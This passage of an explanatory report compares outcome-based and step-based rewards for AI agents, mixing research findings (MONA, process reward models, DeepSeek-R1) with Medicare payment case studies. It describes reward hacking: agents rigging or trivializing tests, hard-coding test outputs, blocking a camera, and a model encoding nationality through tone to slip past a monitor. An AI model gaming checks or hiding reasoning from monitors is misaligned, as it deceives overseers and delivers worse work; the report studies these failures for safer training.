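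The best choice is to divide effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.25, which puts 8 units into the measured dimension and 2 into the other.

The proof of the general result uses the same reasoning. An agent with a limited budget shifts effort between dimensions until the last unit of effort brings the same gain in each, according to its own weights. At the user's preferred split of 5 and 5, the last unit brings the agent twice as much in the measured dimension, so it moves effort there until diminishing returns make the gains equal. Wang and Huang conclude that this shift happens under any training method, as long as the evaluation omits some dimension of quality and the agent gives the reward any weight.

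In the example, the agent cuts its effort on the unmeasured dimension by 60 percent, but total quality falls by only about 5 percent, from 4.47 to 4.24. The size of this loss depends heavily on the weights.

| *λ* | Reward weight | Effort on measured dimension | Effort on unmeasured dimension | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
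| 0.5 | 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 29% |

These losses are relative to an ideal use of the same budget. If further training also makes the agent more capable, users may still be better off. With 30 units of effort and the same weights, the agent would spend 24 on the measured dimension and 6 on the other, which is more on each than the ideal agent would spend with 10 units.

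### What more measurement changes

Measuring a second dimension usually helps overall, but it can make the remaining unmeasured ones worse. Suppose an agent divides 15 units of effort among three equally important dimensions, with the same *λ* of 0.5. If the developer measures only the first, the agent spends 10 units on it and 2.5 on each of the others. If the developer also measures the second, the agent spends 6.7 units on each measured dimension and 1.7 on the third. Total quality rises by 2 percent, but the third dimension loses a third of its effort. In Wang and colleagues' simulated hospital, audits of coding similarly led care teams to select easier patients. At moderate incentives, upcoding and rejections declined, but delays and the targeting of performance scores increased.

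Measuring every dimension does not ensure the right balance between them. If the developer measures both dimensions in the original example but gives the first a reward weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, the agent again spends 8 on the first and 2 on the second. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) makes the general point that a proxy can depend on every feature of what people value and still combine those features too simply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some weightings lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

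A single outcome score can guide effort across several aspects of quality if it changes by the right amount when each aspect changes. In the two-dimension example, an agent that maximizes the single score √*e*₁ + √*e*₂ spends 5 on each dimension. Wang and Huang's argument that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves the rest uncontrolled is therefore too strong. A test suite that ignores security does fall short, because its score doesn't change when security does. A reward based on whether the customer is still satisfied a year later would come closer, but the developer would have to wait a year for it.

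Wang and Huang also claim that coverage must fall toward zero as agents gain tools. Adding a tool takes a roughly constant amount of engineering, but the new tool can interact with every existing one. Ten tools form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. If a developer runs five checks per tool, and each check covers one pair, the checks cover every pair among ten tools, about 10 percent of the pairs among 100, and 1 percent among 1,000.

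This calculation assumes that nearly every pair of tools creates a separate aspect of quality that needs its own check. The tools in many pairs may not interact, and one check can cover many pairs. For example, a rule that blocks customers' card numbers from leaving the company's network applies to every tool that could send them.

Lower coverage also does not necessarily increase the loss, although Wang and Huang say the severity of reward hacking grows without limit. Suppose there are 100 equally important dimensions, the developer measures one, and *λ* is still 0.5. If the measured dimension keeps a reward weight of 1, the loss is 0.5 percent, because the agent discounts the other 99 equally and still divides most of its effort among them. If the reward weight rises to 100, so that the reward counts as much as all the dimensions together, the loss is 80 percent. In this example, the strength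 of the reward matters more than the percentage of dimensions it covers.

### How large the loss can be

The first four assumptions imply that an agent will divide its effort imperfectly, but not that the imperfection is serious. In the two-dimension example, the loss cannot exceed 29 percent, because the neglected quality can only fall to zero and the other keeps its value. But a coding agent that neglects security can do damage that far exceeds the value of the code.

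*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit. The agent optimizes only the attributes in its reward, equivalent to a *λ* of 1, and can keep taking resources from the other attributes. If the agent reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is then at its lowest possible level. When returns diminish and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, people eventually end up worse off than at the start.

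The same paper shows that an incomplete reward can be useful for a while. If it covers the attributes that matter most now, and the agent does not waste resources, small increases in the reward also make people better off. A developer can then stop and revise the reward before the omitted attributes decline too far. A toy model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) follows this pattern. As the agent optimized a flawed reward more strongly, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. When the agent instead selected the output with the highest score, the true reward peaked at 0.68 and then fell toward 0.10.

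A small error in the reward can also have a large effect if the agent can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its final goal and, by mistake, a twentieth as much for each step it spends at an intermediate one. If the final goal is worth 100 but the agent must then wait 1,000 steps for another chance, reaching it yields about 0.1 per step on average. Staying at the intermediate goal yields 5 per step, so the agent never finishes the task. Developers who reward individual steps need to guard against this, for instance by rewarding each kind of step only once.

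Whether an imperfect reward can be completely safe depends on what the agent can do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a reward unhackable if no change in behavior can raise it while lowering the true reward. When an agent can vary its behavior continuously, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all behavior exactly as the true reward does or give all behavior the same score. With a finite set of sufficiently different behaviors, other unhackable rewards always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the condition on how different the behaviors must be. A developer who uses a score to choose among ten finished models is in the finite case, while reinforcement learning is closer to the continuous case because it can adjust the probability of every action.

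A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Cross and colleagues show that an agent can agree with people about three of the four ways to set two railway switches, yet give the highest value to the fourth, which causes a crash. They stress that their theorems prove only that such agents are possible, not how likely training is to produce one. Training may also stop well before it reaches the best score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some errors in a reward help a model learn, while others slow learning even though they preserve the ranking of behaviors.

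More capable agents might also interfere with the evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test in 1989, which goes beyond shifting effort between subjects. Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that above some level of capability an AI agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that users could then become worse off as the agent improved.

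Wang and Huang's claim about tools is easier to test. They propose giving the same base model more and more tools and measuring the aspects of quality that its reward leaves out. They predict that these will get worse as tools are added. If the decline stopped after the first few tools, that would count against the assumption that nearly every new combination matters.

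## The case for supervising steps

Checking individual steps lets a developer notice work that the final test doesn't measure. Researchers also argue that an agent might learn faster from step labels, because a final score is a noisy guide to which step mattered. The evidence for this is mixed. They also make a safety argument, that an agent rewarded only for steps an overseer endorses in advance has less to gain from strategies the overseer can't understand. Small experiments support this argument, but accepting it rules out some of the cheapest ways to produce step labels.

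### The noise in a final score

Suppose a coding agent passes its tests in 50 percent of attempts, and starting by reading the error log raises this to 60 percent. One attempt shows almost nothing about whether reading the log helps, because passing depends mostly on the other steps. A developer would need about 200 attempts with the step and 200 without it to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. A reviewer who understands the task could endorse the step after seeing it once.

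Hospitals face similar noise when they receive one price per case. Suppose nine in ten patients cost a hospital $6,000 each and the tenth costs $46,000, so a price of $10,000 covers the average cost. A hospital that treats 25 such patients a year will typically gain or lose about $2,400 per patient by luck alone. For a hospital with 900 patients, the figure is about $400. If the insurer instead paid a fee equal to the cost of each service, the extra revenue from an expensive patient would match the extra cost, and the hospital would bear no risk.

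Chance matters to a hospital because a bad year can bankrupt it. An AI model faces no such financial risk, but its developer must pay for more attempts to average out the noise. Noise is therefore a reason to use step labels only if they cost less than the attempts they replace.

### Experiments with mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two methods. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Some versions learned only from whether their answers were correct. Others learned from solutions written by people, or from a process reward model trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

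The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also measured "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model helped choose one.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
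| Reinforcement learning on a reward model trained from outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding correct answers directly produced nearly as many correct answers, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. The method in the second row closed most of the gap in trace error without using step labels, which complicates the case for them. Its reward model had trained only on final answers, yet its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with whether the answers were correct. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the dataset. The trace error rates are also imprecise. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw would lower the 12.4 percent figure to 2.1 percent, and counting every mistake that either rater saw would raise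 it to 22.8 percent.

About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team used a stronger base model, GPT-4, the harder MATH problems, and far more human feedback. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. One fixed model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a reward model chose among them. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

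Those two reward models had learned from different data, so the team also trained smaller ones on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Step labels still produced better reward models at every dataset size. Step labels and outcome labels give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also locate the first mistake in an incorrect one. Labeling was about 2.6 times as efficient when the team concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing.

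Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result therefore concerns how well a process reward model selects among finished solutions, when the model that wrote them has had no chance to learn how to fool it. OpenAI wrote in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

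Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained the model that writes the solutions, a very small one with half a billion parameters. On GSM8K, it answered 63.7 percent of problems correctly after training on step rewards and 53.8 percent after training on outcome rewards. But in a sample of 45 problems, only 22 percent of its solutions were logically sound after step rewards, compared with 40 percent after outcome rewards. The step reward compared each calculation with a reference solution, so the model received more information about the right answer as well as more frequent feedback. The extra information may have raised accuracy as much as the more frequent feedback did.

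### Recovering step values from totals

Comparing total scores from different trajectories can sometimes show which steps were useful, though a single total cannot. Suppose a trajectory with steps A and B scores 5, one with A and C scores 3, and one with B and C scores 4. If each score is the sum of the values of its steps, A must be worth 2, B 3 and C 1.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, built a theorem on this idea. Their method looks for a function that gives each step a score, so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. A training algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these estimates. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most proportional to

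*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*M*/*δ*) ÷ *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps in a trajectory, *n* the number of recorded trajectories, *M* the number of candidate reward functions, and *δ* the allowed chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage and is the largest value, over every action in every state, of how often the new policy takes that action divided by how often the recorded agent did. If the new policy takes some action in half of its attempts and the recorded agent took it in one attempt out of 100, *C* is at least 50.

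Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can be large. With everything else fixed, the number of trajectories that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the cube of the horizon, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000.

The assumption about coverage matters even more for AI agents. Suppose the recorded agent chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. The recorded agent would complete the new policy's whole trajectory about once in a million attempts. If the state is just the step number, *C* is still only 2. But a language-model agent's state includes everything it has read and done, so matching the new policy's last state and action requires matching the whole trajectory, and *C* is about a million.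 The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful unless many histories can count as the same state.

The theorem also defines process supervision narrowly, as data showing how the total reward divides among the steps. If the only reward for a coding task comes from the final test, all of it belongs to the last step, and step data are the same as outcome data. A reviewer who objects to a pointless edit adds a judgment that was not part of the test score, and the theorem does not measure the value of that judgment.

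Jia and colleagues also studied step scores computed from trial completions, as *Math-Shepherd* does. In the checkout repair, finding the date function and rewriting the unrelated settings file both scored 0.75. The paper recommends rewarding the change in the chance of success, which keeps the best outcome unchanged. The pointless rewrite would then earn zero, but editing the test so that it always passes would still earn 0.25, because it raises the chance of passing from 0.75 to 1.

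### Labeling every *k*-th step

*The Critical Horizon* gives a more pessimistic account of what final scores can teach. In its model, each later step blurs the difference between a good earlier step and a bad one, so only a fraction *η* of the signal survives. After *m* steps, *η*^*m* remains. A simplified formula for how far back from the end a learner can judge steps is

critical horizon = ln(*n* × *Δ*²) ÷ ln(1/*η*)

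where *n* is the number of scored attempts and *Δ*² is the initial strength of the signal. With 10,000 attempts, a signal strength of 0.2 and an *η* of 0.85, the horizon is about 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts would extend it by only 14. The paper places this setting outside the scope of Jia and colleagues' theorem, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Attempts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together, so running more of them in parallel helps less than adding independent attempts would. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number helps no more than ten independent attempts. This limits how much GRPO can gain from larger groups.

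As a compromise, the developer can label every *k*th step. If every step blurs the signal equally, even spacing preserves the most signal for the step that is hardest to judge. In a 50-step task with a label at every tenth step, no step is more than ten steps from the next label, so at least 20 percent of its signal survives. Without labels, about 0.03 percent of the signal survives 50 steps. Labeling only every tenth step would cut the reviewers' work on the 200,000 steps considered earlier from more than 3,300 hours to about 330. Labels should be closer together in stages that blur the signal more.

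Some early mistakes are still easy to detect at the end. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, the final test will probably fail whatever the agent does next. Other mistakes are no longer visible by the next check. An agent might expose card numbers at step 3 and then do correct but unrelated work at step 10, and a reviewer who examines only step 10 would find nothing wrong. To catch such mistakes, the reviewer has to inspect everything the agent has changed since the last check, which takes longer than labeling one step.

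### Why DeepSeek did without step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project that produced its reasoning model R1, then abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned judge would inevitably lead to reward hacking and would need continual retraining in a separate process. Later experiments also found reward hacking. In *Stop Summation* (2025), for instance, models raised their step scores by adding more thinking instead of solving the problem.

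*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the alternative of rewarding outcomes. The model's first version, R1-Zero, learned from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. It solved 77.9 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a demanding high-school mathematics competition, which shows that outcome rewards can teach long chains of reasoning when a reliable check exists. DeepSeek had no such check for tasks such as writing, so it limited reinforcement learning there to a few hundred training steps. In software engineering, testing each attempt took so long that the lab did little large-scale reinforcement learning, and R1 improved only modestly on the lab's previous model. Reliable step scores would be most valuable in fields like these.

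Newer methods reduce the labeling needed to score steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reads a solution, writes a critique, marks each step as right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the final verdict is correct, but no direct reward for its step marks. GRPO credits everything the model wrote, so training makes critiques that lead to correct verdicts more likely. After training on 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on a 100-point measure of how well it located errors in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, though it had an older base model.

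The gains were smaller on agent tasks, where the same small model located the first error 49.1 percent of the time, up from 43.7 percent before training. Another model's verdicts improved, but it got worse at locating errors in mathematics, apparently because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. A judge trained this way would also tend to approve a rigged test if its training data counted rigged passes as successes.

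A judge that only reads an agent's work faces further problems. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose process reward models on data analysis, and none beat choosing the most common answer. One agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5-kilometer risk zone on a map of deforestation. The code ran without an error message, so the judge marked the step correct, but the zone was missing from the map. The judges also penalized useful exploration, such as guessing the name of a data column and learning the right one from the error. Qiu and colleagues built a judge that runs its own code to inspect the agent's results and scores correct steps, exploratory steps and serious mistakes separately. Training with it produced better agents than training on outcomes alone.

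### Rewarding steps an overseer can endorse

The safety argument would matter even if outcome rewards taught agents faster. Stuhlmüller and Byun make it in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for Ought, the AI research organization where they worked. They point out that people often trust a result because of the process that produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they had never launched it before.

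The argument for supervising steps begins with the gap between what people want over the long term and the simpler things developers can score. If tampering with a sensor is easier than doing the work, training a capable system on the score will eventually reward tampering. A developer does not create this pressure to tamper if the only reason for keeping a component is that people understand why it should help.

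Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of an AI business adviser. If trained on outcomes, it would learn from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires, whereas process training would teach it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them with the help of other AI tools. Process training also works for decisions whose results take decades to appear.

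The essay concedes that training the whole system on results can almost always do better on any single measure. Vision and language systems once consisted of separate parts that people understood, until systems trained end to end replaced them. R1-Zero later repeated the pattern in mathematical reasoning.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a training rule, MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by

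reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA values it by

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action based on how useful they expect it to be, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Suppose the reward for the tests depends only on whether they are correct, and trivial tests are easier to pass.

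| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Expected reward for code | Ordinary value of writing them | MONA value of writing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Correct but trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors trivial tests over thorough ones. Under MONA, an overseer who never notices the difference rewards both equally, so training does not push the model toward either. For the model to write thorough tests, the overseer has to prefer them or the model must already tend to write them.

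Across ten runs of each method, MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate high-quality tests. The setup was somewhat artificial. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

A second experiment tested whether a model would hide its reasoning. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always predicted it.

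With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor penalized almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its rewritten applications, it described a tight budget neutrally for a Welsh applicant, whom the data favored, but wrote that the same budget needed careful consideration for an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the original applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without that information.

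The protection disappeared when the researchers stopped asking for a forecast and instead let a frozen copy of the model finish the task, using the result as the approval score. The model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude methods that compute step scores from completed attempts, including *Math-Shepherd*. Step labels learned from known outcomes raise a similar concern. The step labels that are easiest to produce for faster learning can thus bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

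### What MONA gives up

MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. In Go this would be only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. When the score is flawed, however, the overseer cannot tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

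In the grid world with the camera, the trade-off appeared more gradually. As the researchers let the agent optimize over more future steps, it went from failing the task to doing it as intended, and then to blocking the camera. When they made the overseer's forecasts noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, which brought it closer to the point where it started to cheat.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer in this grid world with two trained models. One predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other predicted whether it belonged to the cheat. Heath used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The agents rarely did the intended task, but they trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a learned overseer would do with full training.

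MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the coding experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected output. Developers need to make the steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate. Even then, the agent has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA mainly for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to find and correct most reward hacking.

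### Prior authorization

Health insurers use advance approval too. Under prior authorization, a doctor must show that a treatment meets the insurer's criteria before the insurer will pay for it. As with MONA, the reviewer judges the proposed action before anyone knows the result. But a refusal stops payment for that patient, whereas a low approval score in training changes how the model is likely to act in future.

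*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of prior authorization in Medicare's drug program. Medicare randomly assigns many low-income members to default drug plans that require authorization for different drugs, so the researchers could compare similar people under different rules. Requiring authorization for a drug reduced its use by 26.8 percent. About half of the patients who would otherwise have taken it switched to a related drug, and the other half took none. The rules saved $96 in drug spending per member per year and created about $10 in paperwork costs. The researchers estimated that the savings probably exceeded the value patients placed on the drugs they went without, but this does not show that the patients' health was unharmed.

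Authorization can reduce use because the insurer refuses a request or because the doctor decides not to make one. An AI agent could also avoid making requests if its developer penalizes time or steps. If the agent needs approval to edit the payment code and waiting lowers its reward, it might leave a security flaw alone, even though the overseer would have approved the repair. It might also make the change in a file that needs no approval, much as some patients switched to an unrestricted drug. These are inferences from the drug study, and no experiment described here has tested them on agents.

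The reviewer's incentives also matter. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-state test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which CMS planned to run through 2031. It covers a short list of services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopic surgery for knee arthritis. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Providers who do not request approval in advance have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays them.

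CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for quality, which gives them a reason to refuse too much. A developer training an AI overseer faces a related choice. An overseer that loses reward only when it approves a harmful step will learn to refuse useful ones. If it instead earns reward whenever the agent completes the task, it will learn to approve whatever leads to a high final score, including the strategies that advance approval was supposed to discourage.

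## Overprovision: when each act is rewarded

Overprovision means doing more of a rewarded act than the case needs. It can happen even when an overseer approves only sensible steps. In Ellis and McGuire's model, a fee above cost led the doctor to provide twelve services when six would have been best. Some of the extra services did a little good, but less than they cost.

Overprovision is hard to spot in a single case because an unnecessary service may still look helpful. It is easier to detect across many cases, where the amount of care may follow the payment rule more closely than patients' needs, and patients may do no worse when the reward ends and the amount of care falls.

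### Therapy minutes in nursing homes

Until October 2019, Medicare paid nursing facilities a daily rate that depended largely on how many minutes of physical, occupational and speech therapy a patient received in a week. A patient with at least 720 minutes was in the "ultra-high" category, and one with at least 500 was in the "very high" category. For patients who needed a moderate amount of help with daily activities, Medicare paid an average of $492 a day in the ultra-high category and $336 in the very high category, according to CMS's *Medicare Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF) Transparency Data (CY2013)* (2016). A facility that gave such a patient a 720th minute of therapy therefore received about $156 more a day, or almost $1,100 more over a week, but it received nothing extra for any minutes after that.

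Suppose a minute of therapy costs the facility $1. If a patient needs 600 minutes, another 120 minutes cost $120 and bring in almost $1,100. If a patient needs 800 minutes, the last 80 cost $80 and bring in nothing. A facility that maximized profit would give both patients 720 minutes, which is too much for the first and too little for the second.

Facilities largely responded to the payment incentive. In 2013, 65 percent of ultra-high assessments recorded between 720 and 730 minutes, and 51 percent of very-high assessments recorded between 500 and 510. At 215 facilities, every ultra-high assessment fell within the 720-to-730 range. CMS's *Observations on Therapy Utilization Trends* (2014) reports that assessments with 720 to 739 minutes rose from 5 percent of the total in fiscal 2005 to 33 percent in fiscal 2013. There is no medical reason for therapy after a hip fracture to stop at 720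 minutes. The clustering alone doesn't show how many patients received extra therapy and how many lost some, but the ultra-high share of billed days was also growing, which suggests that facilities mostly added minutes.

In October 2019 Medicare began to set the daily rate by the patient's condition at admission, and therapy minutes no longer affected it. This gave facilities a reason to record more illness, and Medicare has since asked for comments on upcoding (HFMA, *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary*, 2026). *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* (Rahman, White and colleagues, 2022) studied 201,084 hip-fracture patients admitted before and after the new rule. It tested for a sudden change in October 2019, adjusting for season and differences between facilities.

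Before the change, more than 55 percent of the patients received just enough therapy to qualify for the ultra-high category. Afterward the spikes at the thresholds disappeared, and the most common amount was between 451 and 500 minutes. Therapy fell by about 12 minutes a day, or 13 percent, and facilities replaced some individual sessions with group ones. Patients' ability to manage daily activities at discharge did not change, nor did the share who returned to the hospital within 40 days, although the readmission estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 2 percentage points. *Changes in Therapy Utilization at Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2022), which used patients with other insurance as a comparison group in 121 Oregon facilities, also found less individual therapy and no significant change in readmissions or discharges home.

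Some patients may still have lost therapy that they needed. Prusynski, Humbert and colleagues (2026), in *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes*, examined 3.5 million stays from 2018 to 2021. Adjusted for other changes, the share of patients who went home and stayed out of institutions for 30 days rose by 1.0 percentage point after the reform. The researchers estimated that the loss of therapy lowered this share by 4.3 points, while everything else about the reform raised it by 5.3.

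This calculation assumes that patients who received more therapy did better because of it. But stronger patients can tolerate more therapy, and adjusting for their recorded condition may not fully remove that difference. The calculation also leaves a gain of 5.3 points without a clear cause. Still, older evidence suggests that extra therapy helps some patients and not others. McKnight's, a news outlet for the nursing-home industry, described a study of more than 480,000 hip-fracture patients in which an extra hour of therapy a week was associated with a 3.1 percent higher chance of going home. The most severely impaired patients were unlikely to benefit. A facility that aimed for 720 minutes for everyone, or cut everyone's therapy by 13 percent, would have missed this difference.

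### Anemia drugs for dialysis patients

Failing kidneys produce too little of the hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells, so most dialysis patients become anemic. Epoetin, an injected form of the hormone, treats the anemia. Until the end of 2010, Medicare paid clinics one rate for a dialysis session and a separate fee for the epoetin they gave. Whenever the fee exceeded what a clinic paid the manufacturer, the clinic made more profit by giving a larger dose.

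The extra care could be dangerous. *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values* (Besarab, Bolton and colleagues, 1998) randomly assigned 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease to two groups. Doctors kept one group mildly anemic and gave the other more epoetin to raise red-cell levels to normal. When the trial stopped early, 183 patients in the normal-level group had died, compared with 150 in the other. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial gave doctors no reason to aim for normal levels.

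In January 2011 Medicare began paying a single price for a dialysis session and its drugs, so each extra dose now cost the clinic money. *End-Stage Renal Disease* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that use of dialysis drugs was about 23 percent lower in 2011 than in 2007. Because Medicare had based the new price on 2007 use, the office estimated that it overpaid by $650 million to $880 million in 2011. Congress then ordered a lower price, much as Ellis and McGuire had expected for hospitals.

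A comparison of 2007 with 2011 cannot isolate the effect of the payment rule, because safety warnings had already made doctors more cautious and the Food and Drug Administration advised smaller doses in June 2011. After the payment rule changed, patients' red-cell levels fell and more of them needed blood transfusions, which can make it harder to find a matching kidney for a transplant. Death rates did not rise. Clinics had probably been giving many patients too much epoetin, but the transfusions suggest that some patients then got too little.

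### Antibiotics within four hours

In the early 2000s, Medicare began to score hospitals on how many of their pneumonia patients received an antibiotic within four hours of arrival. Hospitals had both money and reputation at stake, because Medicare published the scores, gave smaller annual payment increases to hospitals that didn't report them, and used them to award bonuses in a trial program.

Unlike the 720-minute threshold, this rule had some medical evidence behind it. *Timing of Antibiotic Administration and Outcomes* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) studied 13,771 older patients with pneumonia. Among those who received an antibiotic within four hours, 6.8 percent died in the hospital, compared with 7.4 percent of the others. But the study covered only people who turned out to have pneumonia, and an emergency room doctor has to act before knowing the diagnosis. Heart failure,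 for example, can also leave a patient breathless. If the doctor waits for an X-ray, the hospital may miss the deadline for a patient who does have pneumonia, whereas giving an antibiotic at once to a patient with heart failure doesn't change the hospital's score, because it counts only pneumonia patients.

*Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar et al., 2007) compared 518 patients admitted to one hospital for pneumonia in 2003 and 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54 to 66 percent, while the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 76 to 59 percent. *Antibiotic Timing and Errors in Diagnosing Pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) found a similar change among 548 patients. When the target for giving antibiotics moved from eight hours to four, the odds that a patient met the standard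 criteria for pneumonia at admission fell by 39 percent.

The problem may not have been widespread. In *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder (2009) found no increase in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use in a national sample of emergency visits from 2001 to 2005. An unnecessary antibiotic can cause an allergic reaction or a serious bowel infection, but the two hospital studies were too small to measure how often this happened. Medicare later extended the limit to six hours and then dropped the measure.

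### A video editor that kept looking

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) reports the closest experiment with an AI agent. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to edit movie trailers, using 716 tasks from 43 films. They then tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from six other films. Some tasks involved choosing the right shots for part of a trailer, putting shots in order, or trimming them. The longest tasks, called Fine Cut, involved adding dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures. The agent had up to 100 turns per task to view frames, examine the sound or run commands, and it scored zero if it delivered no valid file.

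One version of the agent learned from the final score alone, through GRPO. A second also received a score for each turn from an AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judge gave +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit. It gave 0 for routine work and −1 for errors, false claims of having checked something, and clear repetition. The training program compared this score with the scores for the same turn in other attempts at the task, and divided by the standard deviation to get a turn advantage. As in the checkout example, it added this to the GRPO advantage for the final score, with a weight *w* that stayed at 0.5. A third version started with the same weight, but the researchers reduced it to zero between the 20th and 30th of the 50 training updates. During that period, at update *u*,

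*w* = 0.5 × (1 − (*u* − 20)/10)³

so the weight was already down to about 0.06 by the 25th update.

| Training | Overall score | Choosing shots | Fine Cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
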